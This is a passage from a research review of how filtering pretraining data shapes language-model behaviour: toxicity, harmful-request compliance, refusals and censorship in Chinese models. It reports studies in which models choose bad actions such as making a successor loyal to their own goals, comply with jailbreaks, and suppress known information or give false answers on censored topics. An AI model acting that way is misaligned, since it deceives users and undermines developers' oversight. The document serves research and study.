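### What a filtered model answers

Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to chat and asked them open-ended health questions that people commonly type into search engines. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. Compared with the unfiltered model, the models with token filtering scored at least ten times lower for correctness, and three or four times lower for relevance and coherence. On everyday instructions unrelated to medicine, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

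Some answers were circular, such as one that gave red eyes as a cause of red eyes. Another began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria" and then kept repeating the word *bacteria*. Others were fluent but false, such as one that listed cancer and heart disease among the possible causes of dry lips. Rathi and Radford describe a wide range of failures but mention no admissions of ignorance.

Ordinary training gives a model little reason to express uncertainty. Chat training consists largely of questions followed by answers, so the model learns to produce something that looks like an answer. When its training text doesn't cover a subject, it relies on what it learned from similar questions, which lets it write a sentence about symptoms and causes but not identify the right symptoms. These models were also weak, with 1.8 billion parameters. A larger model trained to express uncertainty might also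 do so here, but it would have learned this from post-training rather than from the absence of the subject in its training text.

A model's internal representations may still mark a subject as unfamiliar. Rathi and Radford tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers that read those representations, like those Li and Kim used for grammaticality. The probes distinguished medical tokens from other tokens almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, and the small difference shrank as the models grew. So the filtered models represented medical words as different from other words, even though they could generate very little accurate text about them.

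A second test suggests what that difference is. It used the probes to distinguish text about neurology from text about infectious disease, and they did poorly on filtered models. Rathi and Radford conclude that the models mainly separate tokens they were trained on from tokens they were not. If so, medicine would stand out as a single unfamiliar region with little structure inside it, much as someone who reads neither Thai nor Khmer can tell that a page is not in English without knowing which of the two it is in.

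This evidence is indirect. The researchers trained each probe on labelled medical text, so it could have learned to detect something peculiar to medicine instead of a general sign of unfamiliarity. The case for a general signal would be much stronger if the medical probe also responded to invented names or to another subject that the model had never read about. O'Brien and colleagues note that little research exists on what ignorance looks like inside a model, and they released their filtered and unfiltered models partly so that others could study it.

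Even a reliable signal of this kind would show only that the model knew little about a subject, not why the subject was missing from the training data. A dangerous subject that had been filtered out could leave much the same trace as one that hardly anyone writes about. If a developer filtered out several subjects and wanted the model to treat them differently, the probes suggest that the model would have trouble telling them apart.

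## Removing bad behaviour from the training data

A model that has read almost nothing about medicine can't work out what causes dry lips, because the rest of its training data doesn't contain the answer. But someone who had never read an insult could still invent "Your speech had all the warmth of a parking fine", which takes only an ordinary knowledge of English, speeches and parking fines. If language models can do the same, deleting insults from their training data creates something like an accidental gap, which a model will fill when a prompt calls for an insult.

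### Building a behaviour from ordinary parts

This can happen only if ordinary text teaches all the parts of the behaviour, which seems true of most of the conduct that worries developers. Insulting people requires some idea of what they are proud of. Deception requires keeping track of what another person believes, which is also necessary for following almost any story. Complying with a harmful request requires the relevant knowledge and a habit of doing what users ask. Filtering can remove technical knowledge, but developers deliberately teach the habit in post-training.

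A model also has to combine the parts of a behaviour without having seen them together, as small models often did with the phrase "a beautiful five days". This is harder when it takes a long chain of inference, which an elaborate deception might require but an insult doesn't.

Finally, the remaining text must not discourage the combination. Discarding a whole online argument removes the replies of people who objected and the situation in which training could have made insults less likely.

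These conditions make a filtered model capable of behaving badly, but how often it does so depends on what it generalises from. If its training data contains nothing about dishonest AI systems, it might act like the honest accountants in that data, or like the con artists. Experiments therefore need to measure both how often a filtered model misbehaves and how easily someone can make it do so.

### How much bad behaviour a filter removes

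An early comparison was fairly favourable to filtering. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens and tried to stop them from producing offensive language, personal data and badly formatted Python code. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of code. For filtering, the researchers discarded documents with poor average scores. For labelling, which they called conditional training, they kept everything but put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line, then had the finished model continue from the "good" marker. A model trained with these labels can learn from bad text what to avoid, because it has to predict different text after each marker.

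Labelling cut the average toxicity score of the models' text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Of the five methods that Korbak and colleagues tested, filtering was the best or second-best at reducing unwanted output on every task, and it beat labelling on code. But it reduced general ability on two of the three tasks, measured by how far the models' predictions diverged from those of GPT-3, a much larger model. Both methods also made models more resistant to prompts that another model had written to provoke bad output, but the prompts were still getting more effective after ten rounds. The same scorer selected the training text and graded the results, which probably made both methods look better than they were.

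Filtering out one kind of text can also make a model worse at recognising it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that models trained without toxic text produced less of it but were worse at identifying it. Filtering for quality instead of toxicity also made models worse at identifying toxic text, and they produced more of it.

Image generators provide the best evidence that filtered models can misbehave even when the filter has missed no bad examples. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that they still produced some unsafe images when the training set contained none, whichever safety filter the researchers used to check it. Part of the problem was the text encoder, which interprets the prompt and has its own training data. Switching to an encoder designed for safety reduced the share of unsafe images to 9.6%. The remaining unsafe images are consistent with the generator combining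 harmless elements into unsafe pictures, but the experiment did not trace their source.

### Can toxic text make a model easier to control?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, suggest that removing toxic text may make toxicity harder to suppress later. Their reasoning concerns how a model stores concepts. Many concepts correspond to directions in the model's internal activity, and because there are more concepts than dimensions, some directions have to overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of concept i as

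E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|,

where v(i) is the concept's direction, written as a vector of length 1, and the maximum runs over all other concepts j. The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. If toxicity shares a direction with, say, informal speech, suppressing one will also damage the other. In a toy model with 12 patterns to store in four dimensions, the directions for rare patterns became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of them.

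They then trained language models with about a billion parameters on C4, a cleaned collection of web text, mixed with posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The amount of C4 stayed the same, while 4chan made up 0% to 25% of the mixture. Linear probes on the model with 25% 4chan detected toxic text slightly better than probes on the model with none.

The researchers tried several ways of reducing toxicity, including steering and preference training. Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from the toxic direction as it writes. In preference training, the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives average toxicity, rated from 0 to 100 by an automatic tool, for two sets of prompts. The first set mentions demographic groups, and the second consists of unfinished sentences that tend to draw toxic continuations.

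| Treatment after pretraining | Group prompts, no 4chan | Group prompts, 10% 4chan | Unfinished sentences, no 4chan | Unfinished sentences, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Training on sample answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
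| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

The model trained without 4chan posts was less toxic than the other model before treatment, but more toxic after every treatment.

The figures for strong steering exaggerate the benefit, because strong steering damaged the 4chan model more than the clean model. The 4chan model's loss on ordinary web text rose to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model. With medium steering, the 4chan model's loss was 2.85, so it is fairer to compare that version with the strongly steered clean model. In this comparison, the 4chan model kept its advantage on the prompts about groups, with a toxicity score of 8.2 against 19.8, but lost it on the unfinished sentences, with 14.3 against 13.3.

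The result for preference training is more convincing because the two models ended with nearly the same loss (2.73 and 2.71). Training on sample answers produced much smaller differences. One possible reason is that preference training includes worse answers as well as better ones, so a model that already distinguishes toxic from ordinary text can learn more from it.

The benefit has limits. Under steering, toxicity rose again when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, and Li and colleagues say developers would have to find the right amount by experiment. Without steering, the clean model and the 4chan model were about equally vulnerable to jailbreaks. With strong steering, jailbreaks succeeded on 46% of 200 harmful prompts for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. That difference of 15 prompts could be due to chance.

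### Rewriting the harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues compared deleting harmful text with rewriting it. They scored web documents from 0 (harmless) to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections. A language model rewrote documents scored 1 to 3 so that they explained the harm. For example, a page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. They turned documents scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other refuses and gives a reason. They also turned these dialogues into educational articles about ethics.

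All the models then received the same kind of post-training, which included refusals, and afterwards almost never complied with harmful requests. To see how well this would last, Maini and colleagues trained the models further on school mathematics problems and tested them again. Such training is harmless in itself but tends to weaken refusals.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training |
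|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus articles about ethics | 20.0% |
| The same, plus markers on harmful text | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the models slightly worse than no filtering. Maini and colleagues think this happened because the models had never seen unsafe patterns and so hadn't learned how to respond to them. But keeping only documents with a score of 0 removes a lot of mildly sensitive text along with the harmful material, so the five-point difference could also reflect the loss of useful text.

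The rewritten documents are better evidence that knowing about harm is useful, because they lowered the success rate by ten points without the specially made refusals. But they also contained explicit warnings, so the improvement may have come from those rather than from knowledge of the subject. The later additions are harder to interpret because they gave the model refusals and explanations of why certain requests are harmful, which is close to what the test measured.

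The last row of the table shows the effect of adding a version of Korbak's labelling. The researchers inserted a marker at random points in harmful passages, then used a search method that dropped the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to the marker. Because the search also changes how the model generates text, the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the new data. Introducing the marker only in post-training left the success rate at about 30%, which suggests that the association needs a long time to form or is easily lost when it forms late.

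*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same team, varied when the additions began. It used the same data and model size, but some models read only safe documents for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining. With ordinary text generation, these were the safest models before post-training. The least safe had read only safe documents throughout. More safety text didn't consistently produce a safer model, since the models that received it from the beginning had read the most of it but weren't the safest.

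This supports adding material, but it does not confirm that filtering alone does harm, because none of the four schedules used unfiltered text. Sam and colleagues also found that models given the additions earlier separated safe from unsafe text more clearly in their internal activity. These models were not always the safest, so a clear internal distinction doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

### Stories about misbehaving AI

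Much of what people write about AI systems, from science fiction to safety research, describes them deceiving or overpowering humans. A model trained on this writing may learn to predict that an AI assistant behaves the same way, and then behave that way itself when it acts as one. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens.

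One model's training data was filtered using a list of terms to remove text about AI and negative portrayals of other intelligent non-humans, such as the murderous computer HAL 9000. The filter flagged about 9% of the data. Two other models were trained on the unfiltered data plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations.

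The researchers told the models that they were AI assistants and gave them 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 came from different sources and tested whether the effect generalised.

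| Pretraining text | Bad action chosen, situations covered | Bad action chosen, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Filtering alone clearly helped here. The filtered model could still choose the bad action, but it did so less often, and below the 50% rate expected from random guessing. Building behaviour from ordinary parts therefore doesn't have to lead to bad behaviour. The model had apparently learned mostly benign behaviour, perhaps from what it had read about how people and organisations ought to behave.

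This filter was unusually broad, however. It removed most discussion of AI, including accounts of systems behaving well, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer removed only the accounts of misbehaviour.

Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples helped far more than filtering, and that doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. The added documents often describe an AI system that considers the bad action and then rejects it. They pair the tempting situation with what the system does instead, much as a child hears *went* where *goed* might have been. The filtered data contained hardly any such situations.

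The effect of good examples lasted through post-training. When a prompt also asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model trained on extra stories about bad AI also did better than the unfiltered model after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that familiar bad behaviour may be easier to target later, which is the explanation Li and colleagues gave for toxicity. They did only one training run per condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The added documents also lowered the post-trained models' scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

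### How lasting are added examples?

Later training in that study did little to counteract the added text, because the post-training data mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests and had little to do with AI systems seeking power. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when later training does counteract such text, using models with up to 110 billion parameters.

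Their models had to choose ships for trading routes. Some were first trained on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a fair-trading charter even when it costs money. The researchers then trained them on 8,192 decisions in which the ship required by the charter was also the most profitable. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the decisions with ones that put profit before the charter reduced this to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

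The type of later training mattered too. In a different model, reading about the charter increased charter-following by 34 percentage points when the later training used sample decisions, but by only 8 points when it used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Baines and colleagues note that they tested public methods and that AI companies may use better ones. But these results still weaken the case for relying on added examples alone, because developers use a lot of reinforcement learning to train current models.

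Removing bad examples from post-training data can also fail. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes models trained on synthetic records of AI agents at work, where some records included harmful actions. Deleting those actions from the data left the models just as misaligned. Generating harmless records from the start reduced misalignment, so the tendency must have been present in the rest of each record, where a filter for visibly bad acts would miss it. This result concerns text that a model wrote while acting badly, and it may not apply to web pages written by people.

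### Broad domains and narrow behaviours

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that filtering "seems to be more effective" at limiting harmful capabilities when it targets broad domains of knowledge than when it targets narrower behaviours. The argument from ordinary parts gives a reason to expect this, but the studies they cite support it only weakly.

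They cite O'Brien and colleagues' work on hazardous biology for broad domains, and two studies for narrow behaviours. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tests whether fine-tuning can restore dangerous abilities in biological models after filtering, and finds that it may. This study concerns abilities rather than behaviour. In the other, Li and colleagues' study of toxicity, the model trained without 4chan posts was less toxic than the one trained with them until the researchers applied further treatments. Neither study removed a domain and a behaviour from the same training data to compare the results.

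Filtering a domain doesn't always have a visible effect either. OpenAI reduced the amount of biology-related data for its gpt-oss models, but not for o4-mini, a model with similar general ability. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI therefore expected gpt-oss to do worse on biology, but its scores were in line with its general ability. The difference from O'Brien and colleagues' results may be because OpenAI only reduced the data, while they removed it.

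Of the 2026 results, the one from Tice and colleagues fits the contrast least well. Their filter reduced bad choices by about a third on one set of questions and by nearly half on the other. If it counts as a behaviour filter, it is a clear example of one working. But it removed most text about AI, so it could also count as a domain filter. In that case, the result suggests that a developer can sometimes change a behaviour by removing text about the surrounding subject.

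Model size doesn't obviously explain why the studies disagree. Filtered models produced less unwanted output at 124 million, one billion and 6.9 billion parameters, but filtering made the 1.7-billion-parameter models slightly worse. None of these studies repeated its comparison at several sizes. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) suggests that filters which improve general performance at small scale may stop helping as developers use more computing power, but it did not measure bad behaviour.

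What the researchers measured explains more of the difference in their results. Filtering makes bad behaviour less probable, so it looks useful when a model writes freely or predicts what an AI assistant would do. Maini and colleagues instead asked their models for something harmful. Such a request supplies the context for the behaviour, so a model that generally follows requests may comply even if it would rarely have produced the same text unprompted.

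Later training also matters. It reversed the order of the clean and toxic models in Li and colleagues' study, and the models in *Safety Pretraining* differed after training on the mathematics problems but hardly at all before it. With image generators, further training on only safe images raised the rate of unsafe output by about nine percentage points, even in models originally trained without unsafe images. A commercial model usually goes through much more post-training than any of these. For Beam, Reflection trained a separate safety model and merged what it had learned into the final one, so we can infer almost nothing from Beam's refusals about what the pretraining filter contributed.

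## From never seen to not allowed

The models in *Safety Pretraining* refused harmful requests because Maini and colleagues had shown them refusals. People sometimes learn a rule without any such examples. If nobody in a crowded office sits in the comfortable chair by the window for six months, a new employee may well conclude that the chair is off limits, although nobody has mentioned it.

A model could learn a prohibition from a gap in its training data in much the same way if four things were true:

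1. It expected the missing thing. (The office is crowded and the chair is comfortable, so somebody should have used it.)
2. It has a category for what is missing. (The employee can pick out the chair by the window.)
3. It does not put the gap down to selection. (The employee hasn't simply been at lunch whenever somebody sat there.)
4. It passes from "does not occur" to "must not be done". (The employee thinks the chair is reserved, when it might only be draughty.)

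### Noticing the gap

Filters usually delete whole documents, which is the main objection to saying that a model expected the missing text. A model may have learned from protocols for growing yeast what a protocol for growing a dangerous virus would look like. But training directly lowers the probability of a missing continuation only in contexts that remain in the data, so if no surviving document leads up to such a protocol, nothing contradicts the expectation.

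But filters leave many passing mentions in the data. O'Brien and colleagues kept every document with fewer than two terms from their hazardous-biology list. Suppose one in every thousand documents that mention a certain virus would normally explain how to grow it. In a thousand such documents, there would be a 37% chance of finding no instructions. In ten thousand, the chance would be about one in 22,000. An ideal learner with enough text could therefore notice that the instructions were missing, although next-token training doesn't carry out this calculation.

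The learner also needs a category whose boundary roughly matches the filter's. Turkish speakers overlooked a strong pattern in their own vocabulary, apparently because it depended on a property they don't use for that purpose. A filter's boundary can be much stranger, since it may depend on the threshold a developer set for a classifier or on how many terms from a word list a page contains.

Large models have better categories than this suggests, because treaties, news reports and novels all mention biological weapons without explaining how to make them. But many of these texts also make clear that these weapons are banned. A model that learns the category from them also learns the prohibition from explicit statements, so it has little left to learn from the absence of instructions.

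Next-token training doesn't correct for filtering, so only a model that can reason about its own training could attribute a gap to a filter. But a model that can notice that a subject is oddly missing has probably also read that developers filter training data. Once it accounts for the filter, the gap is no longer evidence about what people do, which is a problem for the argument. A model might still ignore the filter, just as many people in Enke's experiment ignored the hidden numbers despite knowing how the numbers had been selected. It would then be inferring the prohibition by mistake, and a better model might not make that mistake.

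### From what people do to what they may do

In grammar, "never used" is close to "not allowed". If English speakers never use the passive of *last*, even where it would be convenient, that is most of what makes that passive wrong. But with conduct, what is rare and what is forbidden often differ. Hardly anyone eats breakfast on the stairs, but it isn't forbidden. People lie every day, though most would agree that lying is usually wrong.

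Still, people sometimes treat what others do as a rule, and children do so readily. In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) cite an experiment in which three-year-olds inferred a social norm from seeing a single action. They add that young children tend to confuse what someone can't do with what they mustn't do.

Most of the relevant research concerns learners who know some rules and have to judge a case that the rules don't mention. They can judge it by one of two principles. Under *default permission*, which philosophers call the Natural Liberty Principle, anything that the rules don't forbid is allowed. For example, swimmers may sing at a pool where the sign bans only diving and glass bottles. Under *default prohibition*, or the Residual Prohibition Principle, only what the rules allow is permitted. For example, a nurse who has a list of drugs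 to give without asking a doctor must ask before giving any others.

### The rules of mice

Stegall and her co-authors repeated and extended an experiment by the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Gerald Gaus. Adults read about a farm with a red, a blue, a yellow and a green barn, where an older mouse teaches the others "The Rules of Mice". The rule book's only two rules are about the red and yellow barns. Participants then rated, from 1 to 6, how far a visit to the green barn was allowed, forbidden or required. Each group had 40 people.

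| Rules about the red and yellow barns | Green barn allowed | Green barn forbidden | Green barn required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice may visit them | 1.93 | 5.02 | 1.34 |
| Mice must not visit them | 5.74 | 1.52 | 2.36 |
| Mice must visit them | 4.02 | 2.68 | 1.32 |

People who read two permissions thought the green barn was forbidden, and people who read two prohibitions thought it was allowed, though neither group had been told anything about it. Obligations had a weaker effect. People leaned towards thinking that a mouse that had visited the required barns could also visit the green one, but their ratings for "allowed" were not significantly above the midpoint of the scale.

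Nichols and Gaus explain the two defaults by assuming that learners expect a teacher to know the rules and to state the most informative ones. If mice could go anywhere by default, there would be no point in telling them that they may visit the red barn. A list of permissions therefore suggests that anything unlisted is forbidden, and a list of prohibitions suggests that it is allowed. Some participants in Gaus and Nichols's *Moral Learning in the Open Society* (2017) gave this reason themselves, for instance that there would surely have been a rule about the green barn if it were out of bounds.

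Default permission is easier to teach than default prohibition. In two of Gaus and Nichols's experiments, with 114 and 49 people, those taught prohibitions clearly adopted default permission, but those taught permissions showed no clear leaning. In another experiment, with 93 people, the participants who learned one rule of each kind answered much more like those taught only prohibitions than like those taught only permissions. People therefore seem to lean towards default permission when the rules don't settle the matter. The tendency is weaker when the new action could hurt someone.

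Young children are stricter. Stegall and her colleagues gave a simpler version to 103 children aged four to six. Of those who heard two permissions, 23 of 34 said the green barn was not okay, just short of statistical significance. Of those who heard two prohibitions, 25 of 35 said it was okay, and older children were more likely to say so. After hearing that mice *have to* visit two barns, 23 of 33 children said the green barn was not okay, although adults had leaned the other way. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), a study of 120 children, reports that those taught prohibitions remained restrictive about new actions until age five.

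In all these experiments, people learned something about a barn from the absence of any rule about it. But they knew that the book had only two rules and that an older mouse was teaching them. A language model's training data is not a list of permissions, and nobody wrote it to be complete.

### Learning a rule from violations

In other experiments in this line of research, people see examples of a rule being broken. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue that people then follow the size principle, treating the narrowest rule that fits the examples as the most probable. The same reasoning applied to word order, where ten sentences in one order favoured the grammar that allowed only that order.

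According to the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), people who learned a rule from examples in which somebody's action caused an outcome extended it to similar actions, but not to people who merely failed to prevent the outcome. In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (2017), Ayars and Nichols report that a single example was enough for people to read the rule this way. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people expect a new rule to concern actions because most of the rules they already know do. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir found that learners also use statistical inference to work out whom a rule applies to.

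People can thus learn a rule and its limits from very few examples if someone identifies the examples as violations. The equivalent for a language model is text in which the bad examples are labeled, as in the work by Korbak and colleagues. A filter removes the examples that would be labeled.

### Which default would a model learn?

Nichols, in *Rational rules*, treats default permission as something people learn from evidence. If language models learn it in a similar way, a filter could have the opposite effect to the one developers want. Criminal codes and terms of service consist mostly of prohibitions, the kind of rule that taught people default permission. If a filter deleted a subject along with the rules about it, the model would read many prohibitions on other subjects and none on this one, which would be some reason to think this one was allowed.

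The potential for harm would count against that conclusion, as it does for people. But the model would have to have learned that the activity was harmful, and the deleted text might have been the only source of that information.

Post-training resembles the experiment with both kinds of rules, since it usually includes some requests the model should refuse and others it should answer. A developer could teach default prohibition by listing the only subjects a model may discuss, as a company might for a customer service assistant. But that would be an explicit rule, and it would work whether or not the pretraining data had a gap. All of these experiments tested people, so they don't show whether pretraining gives a language model either default.

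### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Rathi and Radford's work on medicine comes close to directly testing whether a model can learn a prohibition from a gap in its training data. Their model answered health questions badly, as one would expect from ignorance, whereas a model that had learned a prohibition would have declined them. A much larger model might behave differently.

The same models can also be used to test whether ignorance makes it harder for a developer to teach refusals later. Several earlier studies, including Li and colleagues' work with 4chan posts, had suggested that a model needs some exposure to bad material to learn how to respond to it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to refuse health questions in one sentence and to answer everyday instructions normally. They repeated the training three times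 with different random seeds and tested the models on new questions of both kinds.

The result depended on the type of filter. The model trained with medical tokens replaced by a marker refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing everyday instructions notably more often. The model that saw the medical tokens but wasn't trained to predict them refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering refused everyday instructions almost as often as health questions, so it had barely learned the difference between them.

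Rathi and Radford attribute the success of token filtering to the model's ability to distinguish words it was trained on from words it wasn't, which their probes suggested. This is easier than recognising toxic text, which mostly consists of ordinary words that also appear in harmless training text. On this account, a model needs to be familiar enough with a subject to recognise it, but doesn't need to understand it. A rule covering only one branch of medicine would probably be harder to teach, since the probes could barely tell the branches apart.

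It is less clear why document filtering worked so badly, and this matters because most developers who filter for safety seem to remove whole documents. One possibility is that a document filter leaves many medical words in pages on other subjects, which makes familiar text harder to distinguish from unfamiliar text.

The model may also have learned to refuse more than medical questions. Because the everyday instructions were about familiar things, a model that had learned to refuse anything unfamiliar would pass this test too. Questions about an obscure but harmless subject would help distinguish the two explanations. Putting a medical article in the prompt would also help, since a refusal based on unfamiliarity might disappear once the model had the relevant information.

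### Censorship in China as a natural experiment

Chinese censors have removed text about certain events and people for decades, so much of the Chinese text that developers train on is already filtered. If models can learn a prohibition from missing text, those trained on this text might avoid the censored subjects without being instructed to. But Chinese law also requires companies to restrict what their models produce, so if a model avoids discussing the 1989 Tiananmen protests, the cause could be missing text, trained refusal or both.

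Before chatbots were common, Yang and Roberts (2021) studied the effect of the text alone in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*. (This is Eddie Yang, not the Yang of the Tolerance Principle or the Yang of the grammar benchmark.) They compared word embeddings from Chinese Wikipedia and Baidu Baike. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. Chinese Wikipedia has been blocked in China since 2015. Baidu Baike is a much larger Chinese encyclopedia whose staff review every edit before it appears. It has no page on the "June 4th Incident", the Democracy Wall or the activist Chen Guangcheng, all of which Chinese Wikipedia covers.

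Yang and Roberts measured, for example, whether words about democracy lay closer to words like "stability" or to words like "chaos". The two encyclopedias gave significantly different results for democracy, freedom, collective action and historical events. The differences also appeared in programs that used the embeddings to judge whether news headlines were positive or negative.

These results concern the text that survived censorship more than the gaps censorship left. A word that never occurs in one of the encyclopedias has no embedding there, so Yang and Roberts could compare only words that occur in both, and had to drop six of their chosen words. Baidu Baike also allows only government media as sources for sensitive pages, so the surviving pages differ in what they say as well as in what they leave out.

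Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, show that such text can strongly affect a model's answers. They matched 3.1 million documents in a large public collection of Chinese web pages, or 1.64% of the collection, to news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. This was about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. They then further pretrained Llama 2, an American model with 13 billion parameters, on scripted news. After only 6,400 articles, nearly 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's.

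The content of the answers changed. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said that it is, while the model trained on scripted news rejected the claim and cited China's "people's democracy". But this experiment added text and removed none, so it doesn't show how missing text affects a model.

### Missing knowledge or trained refusal?

Commercial Chinese models refuse political questions much more often than other models. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

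To test whether the training text could explain this, Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English. Censorship has affected Chinese text far more than English text, so if gaps in the text caused the refusals, most refusals should disappear in English. The models refused less often in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was also the only one whose tested version was released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023.

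This points to deliberate restriction, though not conclusively. Models share knowledge between languages, so an effect of Chinese text could carry over into English. A company could also have filtered its English training data, and the Chinese rules cover the legality of training data. Pan and Xu say their results don't rule out a role for the training text.

Some failures are hard to classify even when you read the answers. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. A model trained to hide the truth might produce this, but so might one that had never read about Liu. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found a similar problem with refusals. Some of the responses it counted as refusals stated that the model didn't know the political figure.

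Better evidence comes from models that sometimes reveal the missing information. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, collected 90 questions on 12 censored topics that the Chinese Qwen3 models tended to answer badly. The models usually gave false answers about subjects such as the treatment of Uyghurs, but occasionally gave correct ones. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found sensitive material in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning that was missing from its final answers. These models had learned at least some of the information they left out, so gaps in their training data can't fully explain the omissions.

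Comparing related models helps to show when the restriction arose. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek-R1 censored and gave them to DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training. V3 censored only 13.4% of them. Some drop was inevitable because the researchers had selected only prompts that R1 censored, but a drop this large suggests that much of the censorship came from later training.

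*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compared the internal activity of Qwen2.5 before and after post-training. The researchers trained the earlier version to reproduce the later version's activity on harmless text. After this training, the two versions' activity also matched on all other subjects except politically sensitive ones about China. A pair of Llama 2 models had no such exception. These results are consistent with post-training having introduced the sensitivity, but they can't show that anyone did so on purpose.

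The most carefully controlled study does not establish where the refusals come from. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models requests that differed only in whether they were set in China, a foreign country or a fictional place. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China, so they can't have refused for lack of the general skills involved. They were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the proposed gathering was peaceful and supported the government.

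A model that learned a prohibition from a gap in its training data could in principle show the same pattern. Liu and her colleagues cite research that found Chinese censors delete posts that could lead to collective action more readily than posts that merely criticise the government. Models may therefore refuse such requests because their developers followed the government's priorities, or because text about organising people in China was missing from the training data. Liu and her colleagues say they can't tell from their experiments which stage of development produced the refusals.

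These studies suggest that trained refusal is the main cause of censorship in the models they examined, because the knowledge is often present and the censorship seems to grow stronger after pretraining. None of them removed a subject from the training data and then checked whether the model refused to discuss it without being taught to. State censorship is therefore weak evidence on whether missing data alone can lead a model to treat a subject as forbidden.

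### Could a model tell that text was removed?

A capable model might also infer that a subject is forbidden. If it could work out that somebody had removed the subject from its training data, it might conclude that its developers didn't want it to help with that subject. A child who finds pages cut out of an encyclopedia may similarly conclude that their parents didn't want them to read those pages.

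Deletion can leave useful traces, such as citations to papers that never appear or forum posts that refer to a missing discussion. These traces are ambiguous, though, since no training set contains everything that its documents mention. Even with an uncensored encyclopedia for comparison, Yang and Roberts could not tell how many of Baidu Baike's missing pages were due to censorship. When they tried to create some of the pages, the site automatically returned an error, which was much better evidence of censorship than the pages' absence. A model in pretraining cannot run a comparable test.

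Some filters leave a sign that something was removed, such as the marker that replaced medical words in Rathi and Radford's training text. A model trained on that text could learn where the marker tends to appear, for instance after "The nurse gave her", and so infer what kind of word it had replaced. Document filtering leaves no marker from which a model could learn this.

The clearest evidence that a filter exists is text about filtering. Developers and researchers have published many documents describing what they filter out, and a later model trained on these documents can learn which subjects developers tend to remove and why. A model can also learn about a taboo from people who discuss it. In both cases the model learns from explicit statements, and it could learn the same thing even if nobody had filtered its own training data.

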